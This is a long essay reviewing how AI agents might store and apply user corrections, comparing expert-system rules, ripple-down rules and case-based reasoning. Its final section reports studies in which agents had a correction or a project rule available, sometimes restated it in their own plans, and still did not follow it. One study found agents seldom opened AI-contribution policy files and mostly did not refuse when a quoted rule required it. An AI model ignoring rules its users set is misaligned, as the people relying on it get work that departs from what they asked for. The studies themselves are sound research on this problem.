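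The same applies to Rule 383. The physician wrote it with Rule 184 on the screen, to explain why one patient's infection probably wasn't *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN would then apply it to patients whose cases raised quite different questions.

Clancey's remedy was to record the knowledge behind the rules. This would help only partly on Compton and Jansen's account, because experts give their reasons, like their rules, in a particular context. They argued that an expert system has to capture that context along with the knowledge, and they outlined two methods. Researchers used one of these, ripple-down rules, to rebuild GARVAN-ES1 as a structure of exceptions.

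Experience with one system is not enough to show that experts *never* report how they reach a decision. Clancey's physicians provide some independent evidence for a weaker version of the claim. Their hesitant explanations suggested to Clancey that they were not describing steps they had consciously followed.

### How well the analogy holds for language models

XCON's rules became harder to change, but DEC had good reason to keep paying for the changes. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Bobrow and colleagues judged its maintenance expensive but "very worthwhile". Half its rules changed every year, so it did not ossify in the sense of standing still.

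DEC also had a maintenance group to make those changes. The group sorted reported problems by type and assigned a specific person to each type of real error. The company later set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train maintainers. A person who uses an agent for office work is unlikely to give a folder of notes anything like this much attention.

An agent could maintain its own rules, as the trained curator in SkillOS already does to some extent. This would save labor, but the agent would still need to know what the rules were for. Clancey could ask the people who wrote MYCIN's rules, whereas an agent in a new session has only the memory store to go by, even if the same model wrote the rule.

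The two kinds of system differ most in how they apply rules. A production system applies its rules literally, while a language model interprets a note in light of the current request and everything it learned in training. The consequences that follow are inferences from this difference, not experimental results.

Some of the old causes of failure should largely disappear. A model that reads the rule about tetracycline probably already knows about the damage to teeth and can weigh it against a dangerous infection. Given the three rules about the French client, it could recognize that nobody meant to remove the tax forms from a US tax filing. It also doesn't need an age limit to keep it from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, so its notes can do without the hidden controls that made MYCIN's rules confusing.

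General knowledge can't replace facts that only the user knows. The reason for avoiding tetracycline is in medical textbooks, but the reason one client wants euros may be in a single email. If the note leaves that reason out, the model has to guess, and a plausible wrong guess could be harder to spot than a missing reason. An agent that stores only a general rule also loses the context of the correction. New products, clients and regulations will also make notes outdated, however intelligently a model reads them.

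Several notes in the same context window can still conflict, or together lead the model to do something no user intended, even though one note doesn't mechanically switch off another as a rule could. Such errors may be harder to trace than MYCIN's. TEIRESIAS could list the exact rules behind a conclusion, whereas ACE relies on the model's own judgment of which items in its playbook helped or misled it. Because a model interprets notes, it can also apply one too broadly, which a literal rule with well-chosen conditions would prevent.

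Rerunning old cases is still a useful check, but it is less conclusive with a model, which may respond differently to the same input each time. MYCIN's developers could test each change against past patients because they had kept the cases. An agent can do the same only if it keeps its episodes after writing the lessons.

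## The case for storing rules as exceptions

Ripple-down rules store an old case with every rule, so an expert who changes the system can always check the change against a case. After their trouble with GARVAN-ES1, the thyroid program, Compton and Jansen wanted each correction to apply only in the context that prompted it. The expert therefore leaves the faulty rule unchanged and attaches an exception to it.

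### How an exception enters the tree

*Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by Gaines and Compton, describes the rules as a tree. The top of the tree is a default answer that applies to every case. Each rule below it has up to two links, one that the program follows if the rule's conditions hold and one that it follows if they don't. The last rule whose conditions held supplies the answer.

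When an expert notices a wrong answer, a correction takes four steps:

1. The program finds the rule that gave the answer and displays the case stored with it, which is the case that led an expert to write that rule.
2. The expert states the right answer and chooses one or more features that distinguish the new case from the stored one.
3. Those features become the conditions of a new rule. The program attaches it at the end of the path that the new case followed.
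4. The program stores the new case with the new rule, ready for the next comparison.

Suppose the agent in the euro example worked this way, with dollars as its default. After the first correction, the user compares the French client with an American one and picks the client's country as the difference. Later the agent puts the French client's US tax filing into euros, and the user objects again. This time the stored case is the quarterly report for the same client, so the country can't explain why the two documents need different currencies, but the type of document can. The rules now look like this:

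- Give amounts in dollars.
  - Except: if the client is French, use euros.
    - Except: if the document is a US tax filing, use dollars.

The method doesn't prevent the first mistake of each kind. On the five test tasks, the agent would at first get the tax filing wrong, and also the German client's report, which the rule about French clients doesn't cover. It would score 3 of 5, the same as with the plain lesson "French clients". Two more corrections would bring it to 5 of 5, and each would change only the answer it corrected.

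### Why the effect of an addition is contained

Every case follows one path through the tree and receives one answer. A new rule sits at the end of a path, so it can change the answer only for cases that meet its conditions and would otherwise have taken their answer from the rule the expert is correcting. The expert therefore needs to think about only that rule and the cases under it, even if the system has thousands of rules.

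Editing the old rule would be riskier. Gaines and Compton point out that if an expert changed its conditions, some cases might no longer match it and would fall back to the rule above, so the expert would have to consider the cases under both rules.

Containment also depends on the fact that no rule in a basic ripple-down system uses another rule's conclusion as a condition. The earlier fix about head offices therefore couldn't have spread to the tax filing in that way. Compton, Preston and colleagues say in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that this is what makes it fairly simple to keep old cases on their old paths.

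This restriction suits classification, where the system attaches a label or comment to a case. It fits badly with work in which one part of an answer depends on another, such as XCON's task of configuring a computer. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes an extension that lets the conclusions of one tree serve as conditions in others. The extended system can express more, but changing one concept can then alter another, so keeping the whole consistent becomes difficult again. Much of what agents do also involves steps that depend on earlier ones. An exception that changes how an agent reads a file in step 2 may apply only to the cases it was written for and still affect everything the agent does from step 3 on.

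### Case 41 and the reach of an exception

Gaines and Compton work through a correction from the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1. In each rule's name, the number before the point identifies the case that prompted the rule, and the number after it identifies a diagnosis. Case 41 was a patient with low T3 and FTI, two measures of thyroid hormone, which satisfied rule 2.32. The program then tried that rule's exception, 25.11, which requires a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The patient met that condition too, so the program gave diagnosis 11 when the correct diagnosis was 15.

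Only one earlier patient, case 25, had received a diagnosis from rule 25.11, so the expert had to find a condition that was true of case 41 but not of case 25.

| Feature | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | low | low |
| TSH | high | high |
| Sick | false | true |
| Ovulatory | true | false |
| Borderline TSH entry | missing | high |
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 15 |

Gaines and Compton list the last three features above the diagnosis as the relevant differences. The expert chose the first, "sick is true", and it became rule 41.15, which gives diagnosis 15 as an exception to rule 25.11.

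The expert could have written seven rules from these three differences, using any one, any two, or all three. All seven would have diagnosed both patients correctly and would differ only on patients the system had not yet seen. A rule that requires only "sick" gives diagnosis 15 to every later sick patient who reaches rule 25.11, including those who are ovulatory. A rule that requires all three features would apply to far fewer people, so the expert might soon have to write another for a similar patient.

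The comparison with case 25 narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. As with "give the amounts in euros", someone still has to decide how far the rule should reach, and here the expert must do so from medical knowledge. If the decision is wrong, the tree at least limits the errors to patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from rule 25.11.

Experts seem to prefer broad exceptions. The hand-built version of GARVAN-ES1 averaged 1.3 conditions per rule, while a similar tree built by a program called Induct from the same 9,514 cases averaged 2.5. Gaines and Compton take this as a sign that the expert tended to make the smallest distinction that worked.

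A program can also choose the distinguishing feature. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a decision tree that gradually takes over answering from a supervising language model. When the model contradicts a rule in the tree, the program compares the two situations feature by feature, in a preset order, and splits the rule at the first difference. That difference may not be the one that mattered. To compensate, the system acts on a rule only after the model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and it refers situations back to the model if the path that covers them keeps being contradicted.

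### The record in medical laboratories

Ripple-down rules have been in routine use for much longer than any AI agent's memory. The original GARVAN-ES1 had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. According to Gaines and Compton, the version rebuilt with ripple-down rules needed about 550 simpler rules, and an expert could add ten an hour instead of about two a day. This increase in speed probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, since whoever rebuilt the program was working on diagnoses that the original already covered.

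The rebuilt rules were about as accurate as rules from machine learning. On 1,514 cases not used to build them, the hand-built rules had an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 2.71% for a standard learning program and 2.31% for Induct. But Induct needed only 195 rules. It could look for patterns in 8,000 cases at once, while the expert responded to each error separately. A tree built by patching one error at a time can therefore be much larger than necessary.

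PEIRS was the first ripple-down system in clinical use. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that it ran for about four years in the chemical pathology department of St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. It wrote comments to help doctors interpret laboratory results. A pathologist in training built about 200 rules before it went into service and added more while it was running, bringing the total to about 2,000. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it because a new information system could not exchange cases with it.

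Members of the PEIRS group and others then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006) reports that one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months. Another set of rules grew to 3,000 over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analyzes the company's logs and shows that experts kept adding rules for years and, in contrast to XCON's maintainers, could do so very quickly regardless of how large or old the system was.

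Most of these figures come from people who developed the method or sell it, and Compton holds a small number of shares in Pacific Knowledge Systems. The logs also measure how long it took to add a rule, which is weak evidence of whether the resulting comments were right. But busy pathologists probably wouldn't have kept adding rules for eight years if the comments had been useless. The record is good evidence that a large collection of corrections can stay easy to extend, at least in laboratory medicine.

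The evidence that ripple-down rules would work in other fields is weaker. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* lists uses in online retail, address cleaning and advice for pharmacists, but reports that in all but one of the known industrial cases, someone with earlier direct experience of the method had promoted it. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* leaves open whether experts in other fields would keep adding rules.

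### Agent Gym: from an expert's comment to a tested rule

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. The system, developed at Google Cloud, leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards. Compton's group had already used ripple-down rules this way in a 2009 project on detecting duplicate invoices, where the underlying system's answer stood unless a rule overrode it (*Paul Compton's home page*).

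Agent Gym's example is also an invoice-processing agent. An expert looks at one of its decisions and explains in ordinary language what should have happened. A language model reads this comment along with the case, the existing rules and a handbook of business rules, and proposes conditions for a correction. Ordinary program code then tests the proposal:

1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
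2. It checks that the rule applies to the invoice the expert commented on. If it doesn't, the language model broadens the conditions.
3. It runs the conditions against a sample of stored cases. If the rule applies to cases it wasn't meant for, the model narrows it, for instance by adding the vendor's name, a range of amounts or a type of service.

The cycle runs up to three times. If the rule still catches other cases, the expert sees a warning. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it.

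Once a rule is in force, code alone decides whether its conditions match, so the same output always triggers the same rules. This avoids one weakness of written notes, which an agent may read but not follow. The correction can be a fixed edit, or a language model can work out new values for particular fields or continue a process that the agent stopped too early.

The test against stored cases resembles the comparison between cases 41 and 25, but in a ripple-down system, an expert has confirmed the right answer for each stored case. Agent Gym counts matches in a sample of existing cases, and some of those may contain the mistake that the expert has just pointed out. Suppose a rule about euros matches a German client's report that the agent wrongly prepared in dollars. If the system treats that match as unintended, the model will narrow the rule until it no longer covers the German client,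 perhaps by naming the French one. The check against overgeneralization would then produce an overfitted rule. An expert who recognizes that the German report was also wrong could reject that rule.

Omran and colleagues say that the cycle guarantees the correctness of a rule before a person approves it. This is too strong, because the cycle tests only a sample and can end with unresolved matches. Their evaluation consists of a working implementation for invoices and a suite of software tests, which cover such things as whether conditions match properly and whether the program detects conflicts between rules. They report no figures on whether the agent became more accurate, how the rules performed on new invoices or how much of an expert's time the system needed. Agent Gym shows that someone can build such a system for agents, and whether its rules generalize is still unknown. (Later experiments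 on scoped rules with automatic checks provide some of the missing measurements.)

### Repeated rules and the order of corrections

An exception applies only under the rule the expert attached it to, so the expert sometimes has to enter the same knowledge more than once. In the euro example, the user would correct the German client's report by adding a rule for German clients beside the one for French clients. But the exception for US tax filings sits under the French rule, so the German client's tax filing would come out in euros and the user would have to make the same correction again. If the first correction had covered "clients in euro countries", one exception for tax filings would have been enough. The shape of the tree and the work needed to build it therefore depend on which cases come first and how the expert describes them.

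In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton measured this with data on chess endgames, tic-tac-toe and thyroid tests. A program that had learned the domain from the full data set took the place of a person and chose the conditions for each new rule. They presented each data set in nine random orders. The results varied with the order, generally more for the original method than for a later version that can give several answers to one case.

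In the later version, the program checks all the rules at a given level instead of stopping at the first match. An expert can put a widely useful rule at the top of the tree, where no other rule blocks it. More old cases can then reach the new rule, and the expert has to distinguish the new case from all of them. This was manageable even with every new rule at the top, since the simulated experts with any real knowledge needed on average between two and six comparisons per rule. However, a wrong answer can come from several rules at once, and each of them needs its own exception. Richards notes that commercial versions add the duplicate exceptions automatically.

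The experiment also tested how well the stored cases protect earlier work. The developing systems got some cases wrong that they had previously handled correctly, but far fewer than they did unseen cases. Preston, Compton and colleagues explain in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the check is "not total validation", because it covers only the stored cases. The system stores only the cases that prompted a correction, not the many it got right without help.

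*RIMRULE* (2026), which describes a way for language-model agents to learn rules from their failures, rejects learning rules one after another because the result depends on the order of the data and the process is hard to scale. The system writes candidate rules for each failure independently, then selects a compact set from all of them. This should reduce duplication, but it also gives up the guarantee that a new correction can affect only the cases under one old rule.

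### Changing circumstances and tired reviewers

In the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or edits a rule. If the French client moves its accounts to dollars, the user adds an exception below the old rule. This is safe for a few changes but becomes cumbersome when much of the domain changes at once.

Thyroid testing at the Garvan Institute changed over time. Gaines and Compton divided about ten years of its records into eight consecutive parts and had a program called Induct build a set of rules from each. The rules from the first part had an error rate of 0.52% on the records they were built from, 4.34% on the next part and 12.27% on the last. The rules received no further corrections, so these figures show how quickly a fixed set can become outdated, but they don't show how well a maintained set would have done. Richards cites later simulations in which deleting and pruning rules was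 very effective when the environment changed. Agent Gym lets experts disable or delete rules, but it doesn't yet track which ones have stopped being useful.

Someone also has to notice the errors. PEIRS had a pathologist who checked its comments as part of the job, but a person who delegates work to an agent often does so to avoid checking it. Compton and colleagues tried to reduce this burden by adding a warning whenever a case had a feature outside the range of earlier cases on that path. In a rebuild of 600 rules from a medical system, the warnings caught every error but were unnecessary in about 40% of cases. In a larger study with simulated experts, they caught many but not all of the errors.

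If an expert approves a wrong answer and the system stores that case, later rules have to preserve the answer, so one missed error can affect more than one document. The software that Preston and colleagues describe lets the expert correct this by assigning the new conclusion to the old case, but only an expert who doubts the earlier judgment will do so.

### From rows of data to an agent's episodes

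Cases 25 and 41 were easy to compare because each was a row of values under the same headings. Preston and colleagues acknowledge that someone must design a suitable data model before experts can add rules on their own. Even then, the list of differences between cases could become too long for an expert to review, and Richards reports that many later systems dropped the list.

An agent's episode has no such headings. The correction about euros came with a request, a conversation, several files and a finished report, which differ from those of any other episode in many ways. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* handles this by reducing each situation to a fixed set of measurements, which works only if its designers know in advance what will matter. Agent Gym requires the agent to produce structured output, which is natural in invoice processing.

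A language model could instead apply exceptions written in ordinary language. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes such a system for classifying written reports. When a rule covers a report it shouldn't, one model reads the rule, the report and the correct label, and proposes exceptions. Another judges whether a rule applies to a given report and can abstain if it can't tell. This removes the need for fixed headings, but it weakens the guarantee that made exceptions attractive. In the program, rule 41.15 provably affects only patients who reach rule 25.11, because "TSH is high" is either true or false of each row. But a model might have to judge whether a client "is French" when the company has its head office in Paris and its accounts department in Chicago. The cases an exception covers would then depend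 on the model's interpretation, which could change from one day to the next.

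## The case for keeping cases and generalizing only when needed

If a language model has to interpret a written exception every time it applies one, it could interpret the original episode instead. Advocates of case-based reasoning favor a similar approach. Their programs store past problems and their solutions in a case base, and work out what an old case implies for a new problem only when that problem arises.

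Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem a program faces tend to recur (Leake, 1996, overview in *CBR in Context*). Distillation also relies on the second assumption, but its advocates disagree with advocates of case-based reasoning about when to generalize.

### From an old case to a new solution

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes a cycle of four steps. Suppose the agent in the euro example has kept the French client's quarterly report, along with the request and the user's correction, and now has to write a report for the German client.

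1. Retrieve: the agent looks for the stored case most like the new task and finds the French report.
2. Reuse: it keeps what still fits, such as the layout and the euros, and changes the rest.
3. Revise: the user or an automatic check tests the result, and the agent repairs any faults.
4. Retain: the agent stores the finished report as a new case.

In the second step, a program can alter the old solution or replay the method that produced it. An agent's episode usually allows both because it contains the actions as well as the finished document.

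The third step can take a long time. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a medical treatment whose success may not be clear for months. The program can store the case in the meantime, but must mark it as not yet evaluated. An agent that did this would not treat a report as a success just because nobody had complained.

### Why wait for the new problem?

An agent that writes a rule right after a correction has to guess which future tasks the rule should cover. Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, compares case-based reasoning with rule induction, in which a program extracts general rules from examples. Rule induction has to choose which way to generalize before the next problem is known, whereas case-based reasoning generalizes toward the problem at hand.

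An agent that keeps the French report doesn't have to decide in advance which of the report's features matter. When it gets the German client's report, it only has to decide whether Germany is like France in the way that matters for currency. When it gets the US tax filing, it can ask a different question about the French report.

Leake reports that SWALE, a program that builds explanations to understand stories, stores each explanation unchanged and later generalizes it only as far as a new story requires.

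The episode also preserves context, which Compton and Jansen thought experts' justifications depend on. If the agent keeps the remark about euros with the report that prompted it, it can later identify the mistake as using dollars for a French client. Keeping cases may also suit people better. Leake observes that experts who resist stating general rules are often eager to tell "war stories" about cases they have handled.

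However, waiting to generalize doesn't give the agent information it lacks. It still has to know that US tax forms require dollars, although it is probably more likely to think of this when working on a tax form than when writing a note about a quarterly report.

In practice, case-based programs generalize somewhat in advance. They often generalize the labels they file cases under, so that a search can find a case for a new kind of problem. The designers of PROTOS, an early classification program, held that programs should generalize from cases very cautiously, but even PROTOS could merge two cases that differed only slightly.

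In 1986, the shipbuilder Electric Boat, a division of General Dynamics, began developing a rule-based system to help engineers select and adjust valves when standard procedures failed. Aamodt and Plaza report that it did well at first on real problems but soon proved brittle and hard to maintain. The company replaced it with a case-based system, which went into operation in 1990 and handled 20,000 problems in about ten months, at roughly 10% less than the cost of the earlier manual procedures. This is encouraging but doesn't settle whether cases are better than rules, because the savings are relative to manual work, not the rule-based system, and the developers had used the old rules to structure the cases and fill the first case base.

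The results from language-model agents are also mixed so far. In the ExpeL experiments, raw episodes helped more than rules on household tasks, but ReasoningBank's written lessons did better than raw episodes on simulated websites. (Later experiments test agents that keep only episodes more directly.)

### When learned knowledge costs more than it saves

A program can become worse at its job by learning. Researchers call this the utility problem, and they first noticed it in PRODIGY/EBL, a problem-solving program that learned control rules about which steps to try and which to skip. The program had to check all its control rules at every step. As the rules accumulated, checking them could take more time than they saved, making the program slower than before it had learned anything. This form of the utility problem is called swamping.

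Francis and Ram (1995), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when swamping occurs in each kind of system. In simplified notation, suppose a program has to consider N steps to solve a problem without learned knowledge and n steps with it. Each step costs s, and r is the cost that learning adds to each search of the store. Learning then costs more than it saves when:

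- for control rules, n × r > (N − n) × s
- for cases, r > (N − n) × s

Both programs save the same amount of work by skipping steps, but the program with control rules searches its store at each remaining step, while the case-based program searches once per problem. If learning cuts 100 steps to 10 and each step takes one unit of work, each program saves 90 units before counting searches. Control rules stop being worthwhile once a search takes more than 9 units, while cases remain worthwhile until a search takes more than 90.

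Francis and Ram acknowledge that this theoretical result assumes that both programs face the same problems and that searches slow down equally in both. In practice, one store may be slower to search than the other, or one program may gain more from what it learns.

The analysis applies only partly to language-model agents. A long list of rules in the context window, such as ACE's playbook, resembles PRODIGY/EBL's control rules because the whole list is in the model's input whenever it chooses a step. But a retrieved episode also stays in the context window, and one long episode can take up more space than dozens of short rules. An agent therefore gets the full benefit of a single search if the cases it loads are short.

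### Which cases a program can afford to lose

The obvious way to prevent swamping is to delete cases that aren't worth keeping. Minton, who identified the problem in PRODIGY/EBL, proposed a measure for deciding which items these are:

utility = frequency of use × average saving − cost of matching

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, argue that this measure is safe for PRODIGY/EBL but dangerous for case-based reasoning. PRODIGY/EBL can always solve a problem from first principles, so deleting a control rule only slows it down. A purely case-based program can't solve a problem without a suitable case, so deleting the wrong case reduces its competence, the range of problems it can solve.

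To protect competence, Smyth and Keane define two sets. The coverage of a case is the set of problems that the program can solve with it, adapting its solution if necessary. The reachability set of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. Since nobody can list every future problem, Smyth and Keane use the problems in the case base as a sample and check which stored cases could solve which others.

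Suppose the agent has three cases for the French client. Case A is the full quarterly report, case B is a one-page monthly summary, and case C is the annual US tax filing. The agent can shorten a full report into a summary, but it can't do the reverse. Only case C helps with the tax filing. The figures in the table are invented, with matching taking five minutes per case each year.

| Case | Problems it solves | Cases that solve its problem | Uses per year | Minutes saved per use | Utility | Problem lost if deleted |
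|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quarterly report | A, B | A | 4 | 60 | 235 | A |
| B, monthly summary | B | A, B | 12 | 10 | 115 | none |
| C, US tax filing | C | C | 1 | 60 | 55 | C |

If the agent has room for only two cases, it deletes C under Minton's measure and can then no longer prepare the tax filing. If it had deleted B instead, it could still have solved every problem, but would have needed a few extra minutes each month to shorten the full report.

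Smyth and Keane sort cases into four types according to what happens when the program deletes them:

- A pivotal case is the only one that can solve its own problem, so deleting it always reduces competence. A and C are pivotal.
- An auxiliary case is one whose problem another case can solve, where that other case also covers everything the first one does and more. B is auxiliary.
- Support cases form a group with the same coverage. The program can delete all but one of them without loss.
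- A spanning case links areas that other cases cover independently. It becomes necessary only if the program deletes one of those others.

Their method, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last. A second version uses Minton's measure to choose among cases of the same type, so it also takes speed into account.

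Smyth and Keane tested both versions on a program that estimated home values. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. They then let it learn from the test problems as it went, up to a limit of 75 cases. After that, it had to delete a case before adding another.

Both versions of footprint deletion kept competence at 100%, while random deletion reduced it to 86% and Minton's measure to 80%. The program could have solved every problem with its original 50 cases, so learning with random deletion or Minton's measure left it less competent than not learning.

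A second experiment varied the limit from 5 to 95 cases. Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, 5 were auxiliary and 25 were support cases in 7 groups. Full competence therefore required at least 27 cases, all the pivotal ones and one from each support group. At a limit of just over 25 cases, footprint deletion reached about 90% competence, while the other two policies reached about 60%.

The experiments cover one small domain, and the difference between 80% and 86% could easily be chance. The advantage of footprint deletion is much larger and follows from how the method works, as long as the stored cases resemble future problems.

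### Forgetting in an agent's memory

Many simple ways to prune a memory store depend on how recently or how often the program has used each item. *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* (Wilson and Leake, 2001) surveys several, including replacing older cases when the store is full and deleting cases the program hasn't retrieved within a set time. With a six-month limit, the agent would delete the US tax filing case every year before needing it again, and the user would have to repeat the correction about dollars.

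Such a loss is less serious for some cases than for others. A language model can attempt almost any task using its general knowledge, much as PRODIGY/EBL could fall back on first principles. An agent that deletes its only episode of formatting a table can probably work out how to do it again, but it can't work out which currency a client wants after deleting the only record of it. How often an agent has used an episode is therefore a poor guide to whether it can safely delete it. It matters more whether the episode contains something only the user could have supplied.

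Wilson and Leake describe circumstances in which forgetting rare cases is acceptable. Short-term performance must matter more than long-term performance, current problems must be concentrated in a small part of the case base, and the program must be able to regain the lost competence through later learning. An agent can often relearn by waiting for the user to correct it again, but one of the main reasons to give it a memory is to spare the user that repetition.

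Footprint deletion would take an agent a lot of work. To find out which of 50 episodes could replace which others, the agent would have to test 2,450 ordered pairs, and each test might require a full attempt at a task and someone to grade the result. A model could estimate the answers with less work, but it might misjudge which episodes are interchangeable.

The method also assumes that the stored solutions are right. If a report contains an error that nobody noticed, no correct case will lead to the same answer. The faulty report may then look pivotal, and footprint deletion would remove it among the last. Tracing where bad cases came from is a separate problem.

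### Misleading similarity

The stored case that looks most similar may be the wrong one to follow. If the agent hasn't prepared a US tax filing for the French client before, the closest match may be the same client's quarterly report, which is in euros. The agent will avoid using euros in the filing only if it recognizes that document type matters more here than the client. Aamodt and Plaza make a similar point about a physician who remembers an earlier patient. The memory is useful if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they share only a hair color.

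Programs can learn which features matter. In one method that Wilson and Leake describe, the program adjusts the weight of each feature based on how much work it took to adapt a case. Another method uses feedback from users. Leake also suggests searching directly for cases that are easy to adapt, since similarity is only a stand-in for ease of adaptation. These methods answer the objection best where a program solves many comparable problems and gets feedback on the results. A person who corrects an agent a few times a month provides much less to learn from.

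It can also be hard to tell whether the case or the search is at fault. One policy in the survey deletes a case if, after retrieving it, the program has failed to adapt it more often than it has succeeded. That policy might delete the French report after it had led to several bad tax filings, even though it was still a good model for other reports.

### Adapting a case takes general knowledge

A program also needs general knowledge to adapt an old solution, and Leake regards adaptation as the area that researchers understood least. Most programs adapted cases with rules that people had to write, which was the work that using cases was supposed to avoid.

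One such rule, used in a planning program, was to add a step that removes a harmful side effect. The rule applies to almost any plan, but it doesn't help the program find the step. If a plan for X-ray treatment would expose healthy tissue to too much radiation, the solution might be to rotate the radiation source, but a program needs medical knowledge to find that. Many systems of the time only retrieved cases and left people to adapt them.

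Wilson and Leake's survey includes two ways to learn how to adapt cases. Hanney and Keane's program compares cases that differ in only a few features and infers from their solutions how to adjust for such differences. DIAL, a program that plans responses to disasters, stores records of earlier adaptations as separate cases.

Language models weaken this objection far more than either method does. A model can rewrite a French report for a German client without adaptation rules, because its training already covers facts such as Germany's use of the euro. ExpeL's agent did better on household tasks when given only episodes than an agent given none, so it could evidently adapt at least some of them.

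### Growing and aging stores

The fear that large case bases would become too slow has mostly faded. In 1996, Leake already cited working systems with 25,000 and 87,000 cases. Schack reports that better indexing and parallel computing have since substantially reduced this slowdown, known as swamping, in all but the largest case bases.

Old cases can still become wrong. Wilson and Leake use the example of a new shopping center that changes nearby property prices, which makes the stored valuations outdated. Correcting every case at once may take a lot of work, so they propose adding a rule that updates each old case when the program next retrieves it. If the French client moved its accounts to dollars, the agent could store a single note about the change and apply it whenever it retrieved one of the client's old reports. This solution is sensible, but it relies on a written rule.

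Footprint deletion also works less well if future problems differ from the stored ones. In *Feature Deletion and Case Discovery in Case-Base Maintenance* (2023), Schack warns that this is likely when a case base is new or its subject is changing, as with travel recommendations that depend on the season. Deleting cases by coverage can then overfit the case base to past problems.

Schack's remedy is to create artificial cases before deleting any. If a program has the price of a house without a pool and a rule for how much a pool adds, it can construct a case for the same house with a pool. On some data sets, especially those with gaps, this preserved competence better than a standard method of reducing the case base. An agent that did the same with corrections would store its own guesses about what the user wants, and would need to keep those guesses separate from reports the user had approved.

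A case-based system also has more to maintain than its cases. Wilson and Leake list four kinds of knowledge: the cases, the similarity measure, the knowledge for adapting cases, and the vocabulary for describing them. A wrong answer could come from a fault in any of the four, and they say that how to identify which one is largely an open question. Changing one may also require changing another. For example, better adaptation knowledge may help only if the similarity measure changes to match.

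Adding even a correct case can change results elsewhere, because the new case may become the closest match for problems the program used to solve with another case. Suppose the user corrects the French client's US tax filing and the agent stores the corrected version, which is in dollars. The client's next annual report may resemble that filing more than it resembles any quarterly report, since the filing and the annual report both cover a full year, and the agent may prepare the report in dollars too. A ripple-down exception for tax filings could not have changed the currency of the annual report.

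## Whether a stored correction changes later behavior

All four views assume that an agent will act on the lessons it has stored. If it ignores a lesson, that lesson cannot transfer to new tasks or cause harm, and the choice between rules, exceptions and cases makes no difference.

### Reading a rule and following it

The diagnostic test by Zhou and colleagues measures how often agents follow corrections they have access to. It draws on 32 transcripts, each roughly a million tokens long, of one person's work with programming agents over about two months. The researchers found 142 cases where they could match a correction to agent behavior that violated it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent deleted its temporary files before finishing. The task prompts left out the preference being tested, and the agents' stored rules and memories came only from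 the other 123 cases.

The table gives the average for six models.

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0, a general-purpose memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in the context window | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Agents passed almost a third of the checks without any rules, because they would have done some of what the user wanted anyway. Putting all the rules in the context window raised the pass rate by 23 percentage points, but the agents still failed 45% of the checks. Better storage or search could not have prevented those failures, because the agents already had the rules.

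Giving agents only the relevant rules tests whether the other rules were distracting them. With a list of 29 rules, they evidently weren't. Mem0 did worse than both the full list and the list of relevant rules. This may have been because it had to search for the right memories, or because it stored descriptions of the user's preferences while the lists contained instructions. The test can't separate these explanations.

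The condition with checks used the same preferences as the list of relevant rules. It added a statement of when each rule applied and what counted as following it, and a checker that compared the agent's work with those criteria. Together these changes added 16 points. In many of the remaining failures, the agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in its plan, but didn't follow it. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap.

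One person's preferences can't show how large the gap is for most users, but other researchers have found it too. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models programming tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread over the places where a deployed agent finds its instructions. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Every model did worse on rules that went against what it does unprompted, following between 66.1% and 78.6% of them. Most corrections belong to this harder group, since users have little reason to correct what an agent already does right.

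In real projects, whether agents follow a standing instruction seems to depend heavily on the instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' instruction files with 6,541 code changes made by agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. Part of this split is an artifact of small numbers, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so their rate had to be 0% or 100%.

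An agent may also never read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes tests of four agents on projects with a policy on AI contributions. The agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Any memory system that keeps its longer notes in files the agent must choose to open may have the same problem. Quoting the policy to the agents helped with some rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, then disclosed its involvement in 77% of cases. But when a rule required the agent to refuse the task, three of the four never refused, even with the prohibition quoted word for word, and the fourth refused in 10% of cases. Refusing a whole task is an extreme demand, so this result is weak evidence about how agents treat milder corrections such as "don't add new dependencies".

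### How TellOnce turns a correction into a check

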